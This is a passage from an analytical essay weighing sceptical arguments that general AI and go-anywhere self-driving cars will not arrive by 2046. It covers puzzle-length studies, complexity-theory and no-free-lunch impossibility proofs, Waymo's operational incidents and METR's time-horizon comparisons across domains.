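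Neural networks' difficulty with learning continually is a weakness, but Erden's claim that they are "completely incapable" of it is too strong. Companies regularly retrain large models on mixtures of old and new data without wiping out their existing abilities. A car company can retrain one model for its whole fleet, and in the meantime the cars can share a written note about a one-way street that has changed direction. Human learning is less clumsy, but it doesn't spread one driver's experience of that street to thousands of others by the evening.

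### Longer and altered problems

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 study by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models by making familiar puzzles longer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023 under the same rules.

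The models did well on short versions of the puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on longer ones. Near that point they also began to reason less, although they had room to continue. Giving them the correct method for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could nearly always solve a Tower of Hanoi that needed 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that needed only 11. The researchers suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles were rare on the internet, and Marcus would have predicted that models would do worse on unfamiliar puzzles.

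Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He correctly pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models had lost marks for not solving them. He also argued that writing out thousands of moves ran into limits on answer length. When he asked for a program to produce the moves, models wrote a correct one for 15 discs. Lawsen later said he had written the reply partly as a joke, and it contained mistakes of its own. Length limits can't explain the failures on towers that needed only a few hundred moves.

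A small, steady error rate can explain some of the collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes N moves without error with probability pᴺ. At 99.9% per move, its chance of solving the ten-disc puzzle, which needs 1,023 moves, is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. For 15 discs, which need 32,767 moves, the chance is almost zero. A steep fall therefore doesn't show that the model has failed to understand the rule.

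The same arithmetic makes improvement look sudden. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% about 690. Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested this in September 2025 with a long series of simple additions, and found that GPT-5 could carry out more than a thousand steps in one go. Two months later, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at the technology company Cognizant solved a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without an error. They gave a small model one move at a time and had several copies vote on each. The instructions included the method, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could work it out for itself.

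Newer systems have therefore largely stopped failing on long but familiar problems, at least when they can use code or check their work. They also fail less often on altered problems, but GPT-6.2 still gets about one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle in 24 wrong and, without its provider's memory software, loses about 30% of the marks on ARC-AGI-3.

### From a puzzle to a street

ARC-AGI-3 gives fairly good evidence that current techniques can discover the rules of a small, unfamiliar world. This weakens the sceptic's premise as a general claim, because people who held it had expected current techniques to fail exactly these tests. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general AI, and it warns that the games have fixed mechanics and goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

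Driving differs from the games in three important ways. A game program is given the exact contents of every square, whereas a car has to interpret images taken through a wet windscreen and recognise a half-hidden cone. The same move in a game always has the same result, but a cyclist who waited yesterday may not wait today. Players also learn by trial and error, and lose a few points for a wrong move. Dawid and LeCun note that learning this way is impractical in a car, where a single bad experiment can kill someone.

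The games also don't advance until the player acts. A car at 30 mph covers about 13 metres a second, so it would travel about 130 metres while a model reasoned for ten seconds. Reasoning that slow would still be useful to a car that has already stopped, for instance in front of a reversed one-way street, but it is too slow for cones that appear two seconds ahead on a freeway.

Perfect scores also wouldn't show the reliability that driving needs. Even if a model finished 1,000 levels without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or one level in 330, by the formula used for road deaths. A taxi fleet that failed at one unfamiliar situation in 330 might be tolerable if the cars nearly always detected that they had misinterpreted the situation and had somewhere safe to stop. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure whether a model can detect that it has misinterpreted the rules, which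 may matter more on a road than working them out quickly.

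## Mathematical arguments that general AI is out of reach

Scores on tests such as ARC-AGI can rise within months, so a sceptic who points to what AI systems can't do yet may soon need another example. A mathematical proof that no realistic amount of data and computing could produce general AI would establish the sceptic's last premise, regardless of how later models scored.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts arguments of this kind by the limit involved. Some people think human-level language is uncomputable, meaning that no program could produce it however long it ran. Others think a program could produce it but would take far too long, or that no network could learn to do it from a realistic amount of data. Guerzhoy found that a surprising number of the arguments are about learning. LeCun's, for example, is about whether training on text would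 produce a world model, since a big enough network could presumably represent one.

### What makes a problem intractable

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. Comparing every pair of names in a list of n names takes roughly n² steps, or 10,000 for 100 names. Trying every possible selection of names takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 names, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, and intractable otherwise.

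The usual evidence that a problem is intractable is a proof that it is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give a fast method for thousands of others whose solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find, such as drawing up a school timetable without clashes. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

These results concern the worst case. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) gives the example of SAT, the problem of whether a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" can all be true together. SAT is NP-hard, but it becomes easy if each condition has only two parts. If one part is false, the other must be true, so a program can follow these forced choices and check whether they contradict each other. A particular list of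 conditions may therefore be easy to solve even though SAT is NP-hard.

Mathematical proofs are similar. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) argues that finding them can look intractable when the problems are chosen to be difficult, but much easier when the problems reuse familiar definitions and patterns. Language models can even solve some famous open problems. In *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro*, a language model without web access made eight attempts at a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and all eight produced a correct or essentially correct disproof. The researchers chose this conjecture after OpenAI had announced a disproof, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on open problems in general.

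Classifying a problem as intractable also doesn't establish the size at which it becomes hopeless. A laptop could solve a problem that needs 1.001ⁿ steps in about a second for n = 20,000, even though the problem is intractable. A tractable problem that needs n¹⁰ steps takes 10³⁰ steps at n = 1,000. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, concludes that complexity theory has nothing practical to offer about the limits of AI. That is a little too strong, because banks rely on codes that are hard to break in typical cases as well as in the worst one, though cryptographers had to search for problems with that property.

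### A proof about learning to be human

The cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI from examples. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person did in it, b. Ingenia can draw error-free examples from D, the true distribution of human behaviour across situations. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which:

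Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ contains those that a person might show in situation s, and n measures how long a description the situation needs. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 out of 1,000 possible replies would be human-like, guessing works 1% of the time. Ingenia's program only has to beat that rate by a small margin, ε(n). This margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia may also fail on most attempts, as long as the chance of success isn't negligible.

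Van Rooij and colleagues make other generous assumptions. They accept that human thought is a form of computation and that a suitable program exists. They let Ingenia use any method, including ones nobody has invented, so a hybrid of networks and symbolic programs would be no escape. Their argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Building a human-like AI by machine learning is at least as hard as Ingenia's problem.
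2. Ingenia's problem is intractable.
3. Nobody can solve an intractable problem at the scale of real human situations with realistic resources.
4. So any AI system built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

This doesn't imply that thinking itself is intractable. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains that cognitive scientists generally assume it is tractable, because people have limited brains and have to respond in a realistic amount of time. A program can be easy to run and still be very hard to find.

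To prove the second step, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives samples that each pair a string of ones and zeros, x, with a single digit, y. Either some short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the computer has to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given the usual assumptions. The difficulty resembles that of breaking a good cipher, whose output looks random to anyone without the key even though a short program produced it.

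Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, give the samples to that method as if x were a situation and y a human response, and test the resulting program on fresh samples. They could repeat this enough times and check whether the best program clearly beat a coin toss. If it did, a perfect program would have to exist, because otherwise no short program could beat a coin toss. If it didn't, there would almost certainly be no perfect program. Ingenia's method would thus solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method exists.

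### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy thinks the proof goes wrong when it gives the learning method those samples. Ingenia needed a method that learns from human behaviour, but the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can generate in reasonable time. A method could predict people very well and still be useless at predicting a cipher. Van Rooij and colleagues use D to mean human behaviour when they describe the problem, but their proof treats it as arbitrary data.

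They could insist that Ingenia's method must work on any data, and Guerzhoy points out that their appendix does require it to learn "regardless of the distribution". The proof then works, but it shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. If D means human behaviour, they need to show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst cases of Perfect-vs-Chance. They haven't shown this, and it seems unlikely to be true, since human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For instance, chess players follow the rules of chess, and people rarely write random strings of letters.

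Learning systems also have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to favour some patterns over others. A convolutional network, for example, looks for the same small shapes all over an image. This suits photographs, because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. Guerzhoy thinks a sound proof would probably have to deal with the possibility that some learning system has biases that suit human behaviour equally well. Nobody has proved that engineers can't find such a system, though he admits that they may never find one.

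A summary of a talk by van Rooij in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, describes the theorem more cautiously. It says that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That wording seems to allow that the right assumptions could make learning tractable, which is close to what Guerzhoy argues.

One possible repair to the argument relies on people's ability to carry out complicated algorithms. A person can encrypt a message by hand, so some human behaviour is as hard to predict as a cipher. Guerzhoy replies that learning may be much easier if the data include the person's working. If the data leave out both the working and the secret key, an AI's failure to predict the result isn't very interesting, because other people couldn't predict it either and general AI only has to match skilled people.

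Van Rooij has suggested that the theorem is not fully general, because it requires the data to come from a distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this requirement still allows plenty of data that no human would produce. The journal that published the theorem has since accepted Guerzhoy's paper, but no detailed reply from van Rooij's group is known. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article, cites the theorem as if it still held.

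Guerzhoy's objection appears to refute the proof as published. It doesn't show that human-like AI is tractable, and he doesn't claim that it does.

### Applying the theorem to existing systems

If the proof were sound, it would also rule out machines that already exist. Guerzhoy shows this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing human behaviour with ImageNet labels throughout the proof leaves the mathematics unchanged, but the proof then concludes that no network can learn to classify the photographs, which networks have done since 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

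If s is a street scene and b is what a competent driver does next, the proof would also imply that no method can learn to drive even slightly better than choosing actions at random. Current language models fit the proof's setup even more closely, because their training consists largely of predicting what people wrote next. They choose a plausible next word far more often than random guessing would.

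Van Rooij and colleagues expected this sort of objection and reply that today's systems seem human-like only because people don't test them rigorously enough, and that they are wrong in "exponentially many situations". The second claim may well be true, but it doesn't answer the objection. There are more possible strings of 100 letters than atoms in the observable universe, and almost all of them are gibberish. A language model could fail on nearly all of these strings and still do very well on the text that people write. Ingenia's problem counts only success in situations drawn from human life, so failures on gibberish would hardly affect the score.

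The paper gives a time frame, "the next few decades or so", which is unusual for an argument of this kind and doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem describes how the work grows with n, but nobody knows what value of n would represent ordinary human life or how many steps a learner would need at that value. Even a repaired proof would need those numbers to support a conclusion about 2046.

Guerzhoy also objects that evolution, a physical process, produced beings with human-level language. If producing such beings is intractable in principle, then either P = NP or something extremely unlikely happened on Earth. Van Rooij's group could answer that evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour, so it never faced Ingenia's problem. The objection therefore works better against the broader claim that building a mind is intractable. It is also much stronger against the claim that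 general AI will never be built than against the claim that it won't be built by 2046, since evolution had billions of years.

The argument still has a more modest use against companies that describe human-level AI as inevitable, which van Rooij and colleagues were partly attacking. Calling it inevitable requires good reason to think that a workable method exists, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved that one does.

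### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others developed in the 1990s, show why built-in preferences matter. If every problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms perform equally well on average on cases they haven't seen (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021, *Impossibility Results in AI*).

The smallest useful example has three inputs, such as three mornings, and an output that is 1 if the sun rises and 0 if it doesn't. This gives eight possible histories. A learner sees the first two mornings and has to predict the third. One rule, "repeat", predicts that the third morning will be like the second, and another, "reverse", predicts the opposite.

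| Morning 1 | Morning 2 | Morning 3 | "Repeat" predicts | "Reverse" predicts | Which is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Repeat |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Reverse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Reverse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Repeat |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Repeat |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Reverse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Reverse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Repeat |

Each rule is right in four of the eight histories, and any other rule would do the same. The histories form four pairs, and the two in each pair have the same first two mornings but opposite third ones. Because a rule uses only the first two mornings, it makes the same prediction for both histories in a pair and is right about exactly one of them.

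The theorem that no learner does better than any other, averaged across all possible problems, is correct, but it doesn't rule out general AI. The argument that it does assumes a general AI would have to beat other learners on that average. A general AI doesn't need to do well on all possible problems, and people don't do well on all of them either. The theorem applies to brains as much as to computers. Averaged across all possible problems, a person who expects the sun to rise tomorrow does no better than one who expects it not to.

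The result depends entirely on the equal weighting. If the sun's behaviour can change at most once in three mornings, only two histories are ruled out, 0-1-0 and 1-0-1, but "repeat" is then right in four of the remaining six cases and "reverse" in two. With more inputs, equal weighting becomes a much stranger assumption. Twenty yes-or-no inputs can be combined in about a million ways, so each possible function is a list of about a million ones and zeros. Nearly all such lists are so patternless that nobody could summarise them in half the space. Experience would be useless in a world like that, but the actual world has regularities to learn from, such as that heavy things fall and most drivers stop at red lights.

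Modern networks seem to benefit from this kind of regularity. The review *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes large trained models as rough approximations to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that gives more weight to patterns a short program could produce. No computer can run this method, and according to the review, the gap between it and real models is still large and will never close completely.

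A newer argument uses much the same idea to question whether "general AI" means anything on its own. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) considers a system that scores pⱼ on task j and asks how low its average could go if someone else chose how much weight, wⱼ, to give each task:

minimum of Σ wⱼpⱼ = the smallest pⱼ

A critic can put all the weight on a system's worst task. The same could be done to any person, so this is no obstacle to building general AI, but anyone who claims to have built it should say which tasks count. "Nearly all intellectual work" is a reasonable answer, though people could still argue about how to weight the tasks.

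If the no-free-lunch theorems ruled out general AI, they would also rule out city robotaxis and language models, since both depend on learning from past cases. The theorems have no bearing on the twenty-year limit, because nothing in them could change by 2046. They help explain distribution shift, since no theorem guarantees that the preferences a driving system learns in Phoenix will suit Denver in January, which depends on driving conditions in the two cities.

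Other theoretical results suggest that general AI is possible in principle, but they are just as hard to turn into forecasts as van Rooij's theorem. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* notes that Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff showed that a universal solver exists, at least for problems whose solutions a computer can check. Levin's method runs all possible programs side by side and gives more time to shorter ones. It is slower than the best program by a factor that doesn't depend on the size of the problem, but if the best program is 1,000 bits long, that factor is around 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

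### Minds as complex systems

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a stronger conclusion in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that engineers can build something with human intelligence only if they can model the human mind well enough. They say that minds and societies are complex systems, that no mathematics can model such systems adequately, and that general AI is therefore impossible.

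In this argument, having many parts is not enough to make a system complex. The planets are easy to predict because a few fixed laws cover nearly everything that affects their orbits. A person's behaviour depends on their history and setting, and new kinds of influence keep appearing. Past data may therefore be a poor sample of the future, however much engineers collect. Small errors can also grow quickly. If a forecast's error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only about ten days.

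The premise that nobody will write down equations that predict a particular person's life is probably true. The weak premise is that engineers need such a model. A machine doesn't have to reproduce a human mind to do the same work, just as a chess program can beat the world champion without predicting the champion's moves. Critics have also pointed out that the argument at most shows what current mathematics can't do, and that an imperfect model may be good enough.

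Landgrebe and Smith can reply that trained networks are also mathematical models and have the same problem with unrepresentative data. This is the best part of their case, and it is close to what Marcus expects. But people also have only the past to learn from, so the reply works only if people have an ability to deal with change that no machine could have. Landgrebe and Smith's preferred definition of intelligence, from the philosopher Max Scheler, suggests such an ability, since it requires a sudden, fitting response to a new kind of situation without trial and error. That standard is demanding, since the human testers of ARC-AGI-3 also used trial and error.

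City traffic is a complex system by this account, because drivers, cyclists and road crews react to one another and their habits change. Waymo's cars still drive in it. They only have to predict the next few seconds and keep updating the prediction, so errors that would ruin a long forecast have little time to grow. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly call a few mapped cities a restricted setting, but the traffic's complexity evidently isn't what stops the cars from driving elsewhere.

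Language is an even more awkward case for them. The book, published in 2022 a few months before ChatGPT, carries an endorsement praising it for describing aspects of language that are "seemingly intractable to computation". Language models show how much engineers can achieve without an adequate theory of how people speak. They still make mistakes that a careful speaker wouldn't, so they don't refute a claim about perfect mastery.

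The book argues that general AI is permanently out of reach. A narrower claim, that it is out of reach with known mathematics, would be more relevant to 2046, since a new branch of mathematics can easily take more than twenty years to develop. But that claim would still assume that engineers need an adequate model before they can build general AI, and language models are good evidence against that assumption.

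### Proofs that some errors are unavoidable

Several other theorems limit how reliable a machine can be, and people sometimes cite them as limits on what it can do. One of them, Rice's theorem from the 1950s, implies that no program can correctly determine, for every possible piece of software, whether it will ever do some particular thing, such as accelerate at a red light. Engineers can still prove that a particular program will or won't do it, especially if they write the program with the proof in mind. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that results of this kind rule out 100% guarantees of security. A system can still work extremely well without such a guarantee.

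*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), a preprint, applies similar reasoning to language models. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. According to the preprint, each round of training produces a new finite system with its own undecidable statement, so training can never remove them all. Even if this is right, it has little to do with ability. Nobody has shown that people can settle every such statement, and a machine could do nearly all intellectual work without needing to.

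Other proofs concern language models' tendency to make things up. In 2024, Ziwei Xu and colleagues proved that every model must give false answers in some possible world. They list the models and define the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. Because the world in the proof is constructed to contradict the models, the result can't be used to estimate how often they will be wrong in the real one.

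Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a more informative result that year about facts that follow no pattern, such as strangers' birthdays. If a model's stated probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, it will invent such facts at a rate close to the share that appear exactly once in that data. Good used the same ratio, N₁/N, to estimate the chance of an unseen event. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model will get roughly a fifth of them wrong. But the proof covers a model that always answers, and a model can avoid the error by declining when it is unsure or by looking the birthday up.

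Declining to answer is harder for a self-driving car on a freeway, where stopping may be dangerous. Some uncertainty about what other drivers will do is unavoidable, but human drivers face it too. To show that current techniques will never produce general self-driving, a proof of unavoidable error would have to show that the minimum rate of serious mistakes is higher than a competent driver's, and none of these proofs gives a rate for driving.

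## Whether driving and general AI stand or fall together

No theorem so far rules out general AI, but the sceptic can still argue from the difficulty of self-driving. The fourth premise is that general AI must cope with at least as much variety as driving involves. The sceptic concludes that if twenty more years of work won't produce a car that can drive anywhere, they won't produce general AI either.

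Some people think a car could drive anywhere only if it had general AI, and others think any general AI would be able to drive. If both are right, neither technology can exist without the other. The sceptic needs only the second claim to be true, because then a failure to build the car would mean that nobody had built a general AI either.

### Is driving "AI-complete"?

In a Wall Street Journal discussion, Ziegler's *When Will Cars Be Fully Self-Driving?* (2023), Juergen Reers, a manager at the consulting firm Accenture, said that reaching Level 5 would require human-level AI and that "there is no commonly accepted theory on how to get there". His explanation was that neural networks can't reason and need millions of examples where a person needs a few. That was a fair description in 2023, but it is weaker now that models have worked out the rules of the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer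 moves than most people.

Raj Rajkumar, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also doubted in that discussion that Level 5 would ever be possible, but he disagreed that human-level intelligence was what was missing. He called it a "red herring" to treat driving purely as an AI problem, since engineers had automated much of aviation and rail without AI. He thought a car could handle obstacles it couldn't identify by slowing down or stopping.

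Computer scientists informally call a problem AI-complete if solving it would take general AI, which could also solve every other AI problem. The term is modeled on "NP-complete", which describes the hardest of the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Mathematicians can prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing how to convert the others into it. Nobody knows how to convert other AI problems, such as translating a contract, into driving problems, so calling driving AI-complete is a guess.

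Earlier guesses that a particular task would require general AI have done badly. People used to call computer vision and machine translation AI-complete, and machines now do both well. One argument for the label is that the best translation now comes from language models, which are far more general than the old translation programs. But these models became good translators well before they could do most other intellectual work.

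### A police officer, a flood and a handwritten sign

Arguments about whether driving needs general intelligence usually rely on examples of driving situations. In each one, a car without general intelligence could instead proceed cautiously and call a person for help. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this remote assistance to phoning a friend. For general self-driving, though, such a call is acceptable only where a competent driver would also have called someone.

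The blogger brad (2019) wrote in *Waymo shows off how it obeys a cop redirecting traffic* that, for years, the most common slide in sceptical talks about self-driving cars showed a police officer directing traffic. Waymo had just released a video of a car obeying an officer, though an unconfirmed report said the car had also waited for remote staff to confirm the signal. Waymo (2024) later said its cars responded to hand signals in real time, and the certification company TÜV SÜD confirmed on a closed course that they could recognise an officer's instructions. Even so, Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 over problems with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where people were directing traffic by hand.

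Recognising a raised palm is an ordinary task for a trained network. It is harder to tell whether the person has authority, which car the signal is for, and what an improvised manoeuvre means. Earlier that month, a Waymo car had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing a freeway so that officers could clear debris. Hogan recalls being confused the first time he met one of these rolling roadblocks. He didn't know the procedure, but he assumed that police weaving across the lanes with their lights on didn't want him to overtake, so he stayed behind them. Caution was enough, but he needed some knowledge of police officers to know that he should be cautious.

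A phone call can also help after a car makes a mistake. On 20 November, a Waymo car moved into police tape at a crash scene in Phoenix. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* says the car drove through the tape, while Waymo says the tape had fallen to the ground. Waymo also says the car stopped when an officer stepped in front of it and signalled for it to stop. The officer had to contact the company before the car backed up and left.

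Handling floods seems to require less understanding of people. In April a Waymo car detected flood water, drove on and ended up in a creek (SFist, 2026, *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads*). Earlier software had sometimes stopped in traffic for small puddles, and SFist suspects that Waymo overcorrected. In November several cars couldn't get through flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

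The cars have therefore both entered water that was too deep and avoided water they could have crossed. They mostly lack a good estimate of the depth, which a driver might get by looking at the kerb or watching another car cross. Judging depth is a narrow skill, and people sometimes make fatal mistakes at it. Turning round takes even less skill, provided the car notices the water early and has another route. Remote staff looking at the same camera images may be no better at judging the depth.

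Suppose instead that someone has painted "Bridge out, use Mill Lane" on a sheet of plywood. This seems to need the most general knowledge of the three cases, because the car has to read the sign, understand it and decide whether it is a prank. But language models are already good at reading and understanding text, and a stopped car can wait for a slow model to respond. Remote staff could also ring the road authority, as a cautious driver might. However, a system that can explain the sign is no help if the driving software doesn't detect that the sign matters, and the car might simply drive past. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past ordinary ramp-closure signs because, according to NHTSA, they "did not recognize" them.

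These cases require fairly broad knowledge of what people are trying to do, but nothing close to the ability to do nearly all intellectual work. Current systems have much of that knowledge but don't apply it reliably when driving.

### Four possible outcomes

| By the end of 2046 | General AI arrives | General AI does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **General self-driving arrives** | Both | Driving alone: cars didn't need general AI |
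| **General self-driving does not arrive** | General AI alone: doing intellectual work wasn't enough for driving | Neither, as the sceptic expects |

Self-driving could be achieved without general AI because a car needs only a few actions. It can steer, brake, accelerate, signal and wait, and it seldom has to plan more than a few minutes of driving in detail. One reader commenting on kraemahz's forum post *Is full self driving an AGI complete problem* argued that a car only has to make the kinds of decisions people make in a few seconds, which leaves out much of what a general AI would have to do. Engineers can also add detailed maps, extra sensors and hand-written rules that wouldn't help a machine draft a contract.

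General AI could arrive without general self-driving because much intellectual work can be checked and retried. Suppose a model writes a working program half the time, and a set of tests reliably catches the failures. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so an unreliable model can still do reliable work. A car gets only one attempt at each decision. American vehicles are in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles, which at 30 mph and ten decisions a second is one crash in about 360 million decisions.

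The contrast has limits, because a general AI would also have to negotiate, which nobody can rerun, and write legal opinions, which are hard to test. Still, a lawyer can spend an hour rereading an opinion, while a driver may have one second to react to a child in the road, so a machine could understand traffic well and still be too slow to drive.

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that general AI couldn't arrive before driverless cars. A machine with human-level abilities ought to be able to drive, so he considered driving a lower bound on general AI, and a very low one. He quoted Chris Urmson, who had led Google's car project, as saying that driverless cars would join the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years". By Brooks's reasoning, general AI would take at least that long. He said he was unsure whether driverless cars need general AI.

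His numbers are doubtful. One reader pointed to interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by decades of phasing in. Brooks insisted that Urmson had meant Level 5, but the quotation reads more naturally as an estimate of how long it takes to replace the world's cars. The logic also depends on how general AI is defined, because a machine that can do everything a person can must be able to drive, but one that does only intellectual work need not.

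The premise about variety is probably true, since medicine, law and engineering together must be at least as varied as traffic. But it doesn't support the sceptic's conclusion. Self-driving cars also have to react quickly and be extremely reliable, so a failure to build one that drives anywhere might have nothing to do with variety.

### METR's comparison of driving with other skills

Sceptics sometimes add that if general AI were close, cars would already be driving themselves everywhere. This assumes that AI improves at similar rates in different fields. The research organisation METR tested that assumption in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), which extended its measurements of software tasks to other fields. It used nine existing benchmarks, covering fields such as programming, contest mathematics, science questions, computer use, video and self-driving.

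A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Apart from an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, METR's model for most of the benchmarks amounts to:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β log₂(h/t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. β averages 0.6 on METR's own software tasks, and at that value a model with a one-hour horizon would complete a four-hour task about 23% of the time.

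METR fitted h and β to the results for individual tasks or difficulty levels where those were public. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to find both values. For those, METR assumed that β was 0.6 and found the h that would produce the published score. It left some tests out of the main comparison because the length of their tasks barely affected difficulty. For example, models found questions about hour-long videos not much harder than questions about short ones. Each trend line used only models that had beaten every earlier model.

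METR needed a different method for driving. It took the average distance between disengagements for each version of Tesla's supervised system from a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps. It left out versions with few miles, weighted city and highway miles equally, and converted distance into time by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. It counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

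The average time between disengagements, k, is longer than the 50% horizon. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, the chance of driving for a time t without one is e⁻ᵗ/ᵏ, which falls to half when t is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. For example, a car that averages 100 miles between disengagements, half in cities and half on highways, drives for an average of about 2.5 hours between them, so its 50% horizon is about 1.7 hours.

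In software, mathematics and science, horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. Tesla's horizon was doubling only about every 20 months. METR found no field in which progress had clearly slowed.

AI was improving at least three times as fast at software as at driving, which goes against the assumption that driving should come first. But METR warned that its driving data might be biased, because volunteers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. METR also had no usable data from Waymo, which it thought was probably far ahead of Tesla.

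Driving was also the only field in which METR measured real use. For the others, it used benchmarks, which developers can run cheaply and train for, and which METR expects to be easier than real work. Some of the gap between driving and software may therefore come from comparing real work with tests. AI might also improve slowly at maintaining a bank's software for a year without help.

There is no known newer measurement of driving by this method. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* repeats that horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. It also warns that an eight-hour horizon describes what a newcomer could do in eight hours, and that someone who already knows the job would get much more done in that time.

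### Twenty more years at Tesla's pace

At 0.6 doublings a year, twenty years would bring 12 doublings, a factor of about 4,100 (2¹²), which adds 3.6 nines of reliability. Andrej Karpathy recalls gaining two or three nines in five years at Tesla, which implies a pace at least twice as fast.

METR's early figures put Tesla's horizon in roughly the same range as that of software models, which was around 100 minutes. Starting from 100 minutes, the average distance between disengagements would be about 96 miles, and after twenty years it would be about 390,000 miles. The result changes enormously with the doubling time:

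| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 years | Improvement | Miles between disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 | 1,000,000 times | 100 million |
| 20 months (METR's estimate) | 12 | 4,100 times | 390,000 |
| 30 months | 8 | 256 times | 25,000 |
| 40 months | 6 | 64 times | 6,200 |

At METR's estimate, which is the slowest trend in the study, Tesla's system would reach roughly human reliability by about 2045, at least on the roads where volunteers use it. A customer driving 12,000 miles a year would then have to take over about once in 33 years, slightly less often than an American vehicle is now in a police-reported crash. If the doubling time were 30 months, the system would still be far short of human reliability in 2045.

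A disengagement is much less serious than a crash. Drivers take over because the car is in the wrong lane, annoys the person behind or is about to miss a turn, and most of these mistakes would have hurt nobody. At 390,000 miles between disengagements, the system would match the human death rate if about one in 230 disengagements would otherwise have killed someone. But some crashes happen without a disengagement because the driver doesn't react. That could become more common as the system improves, since a driver who hasn't had to step in for years is unlikely to be watching closely.

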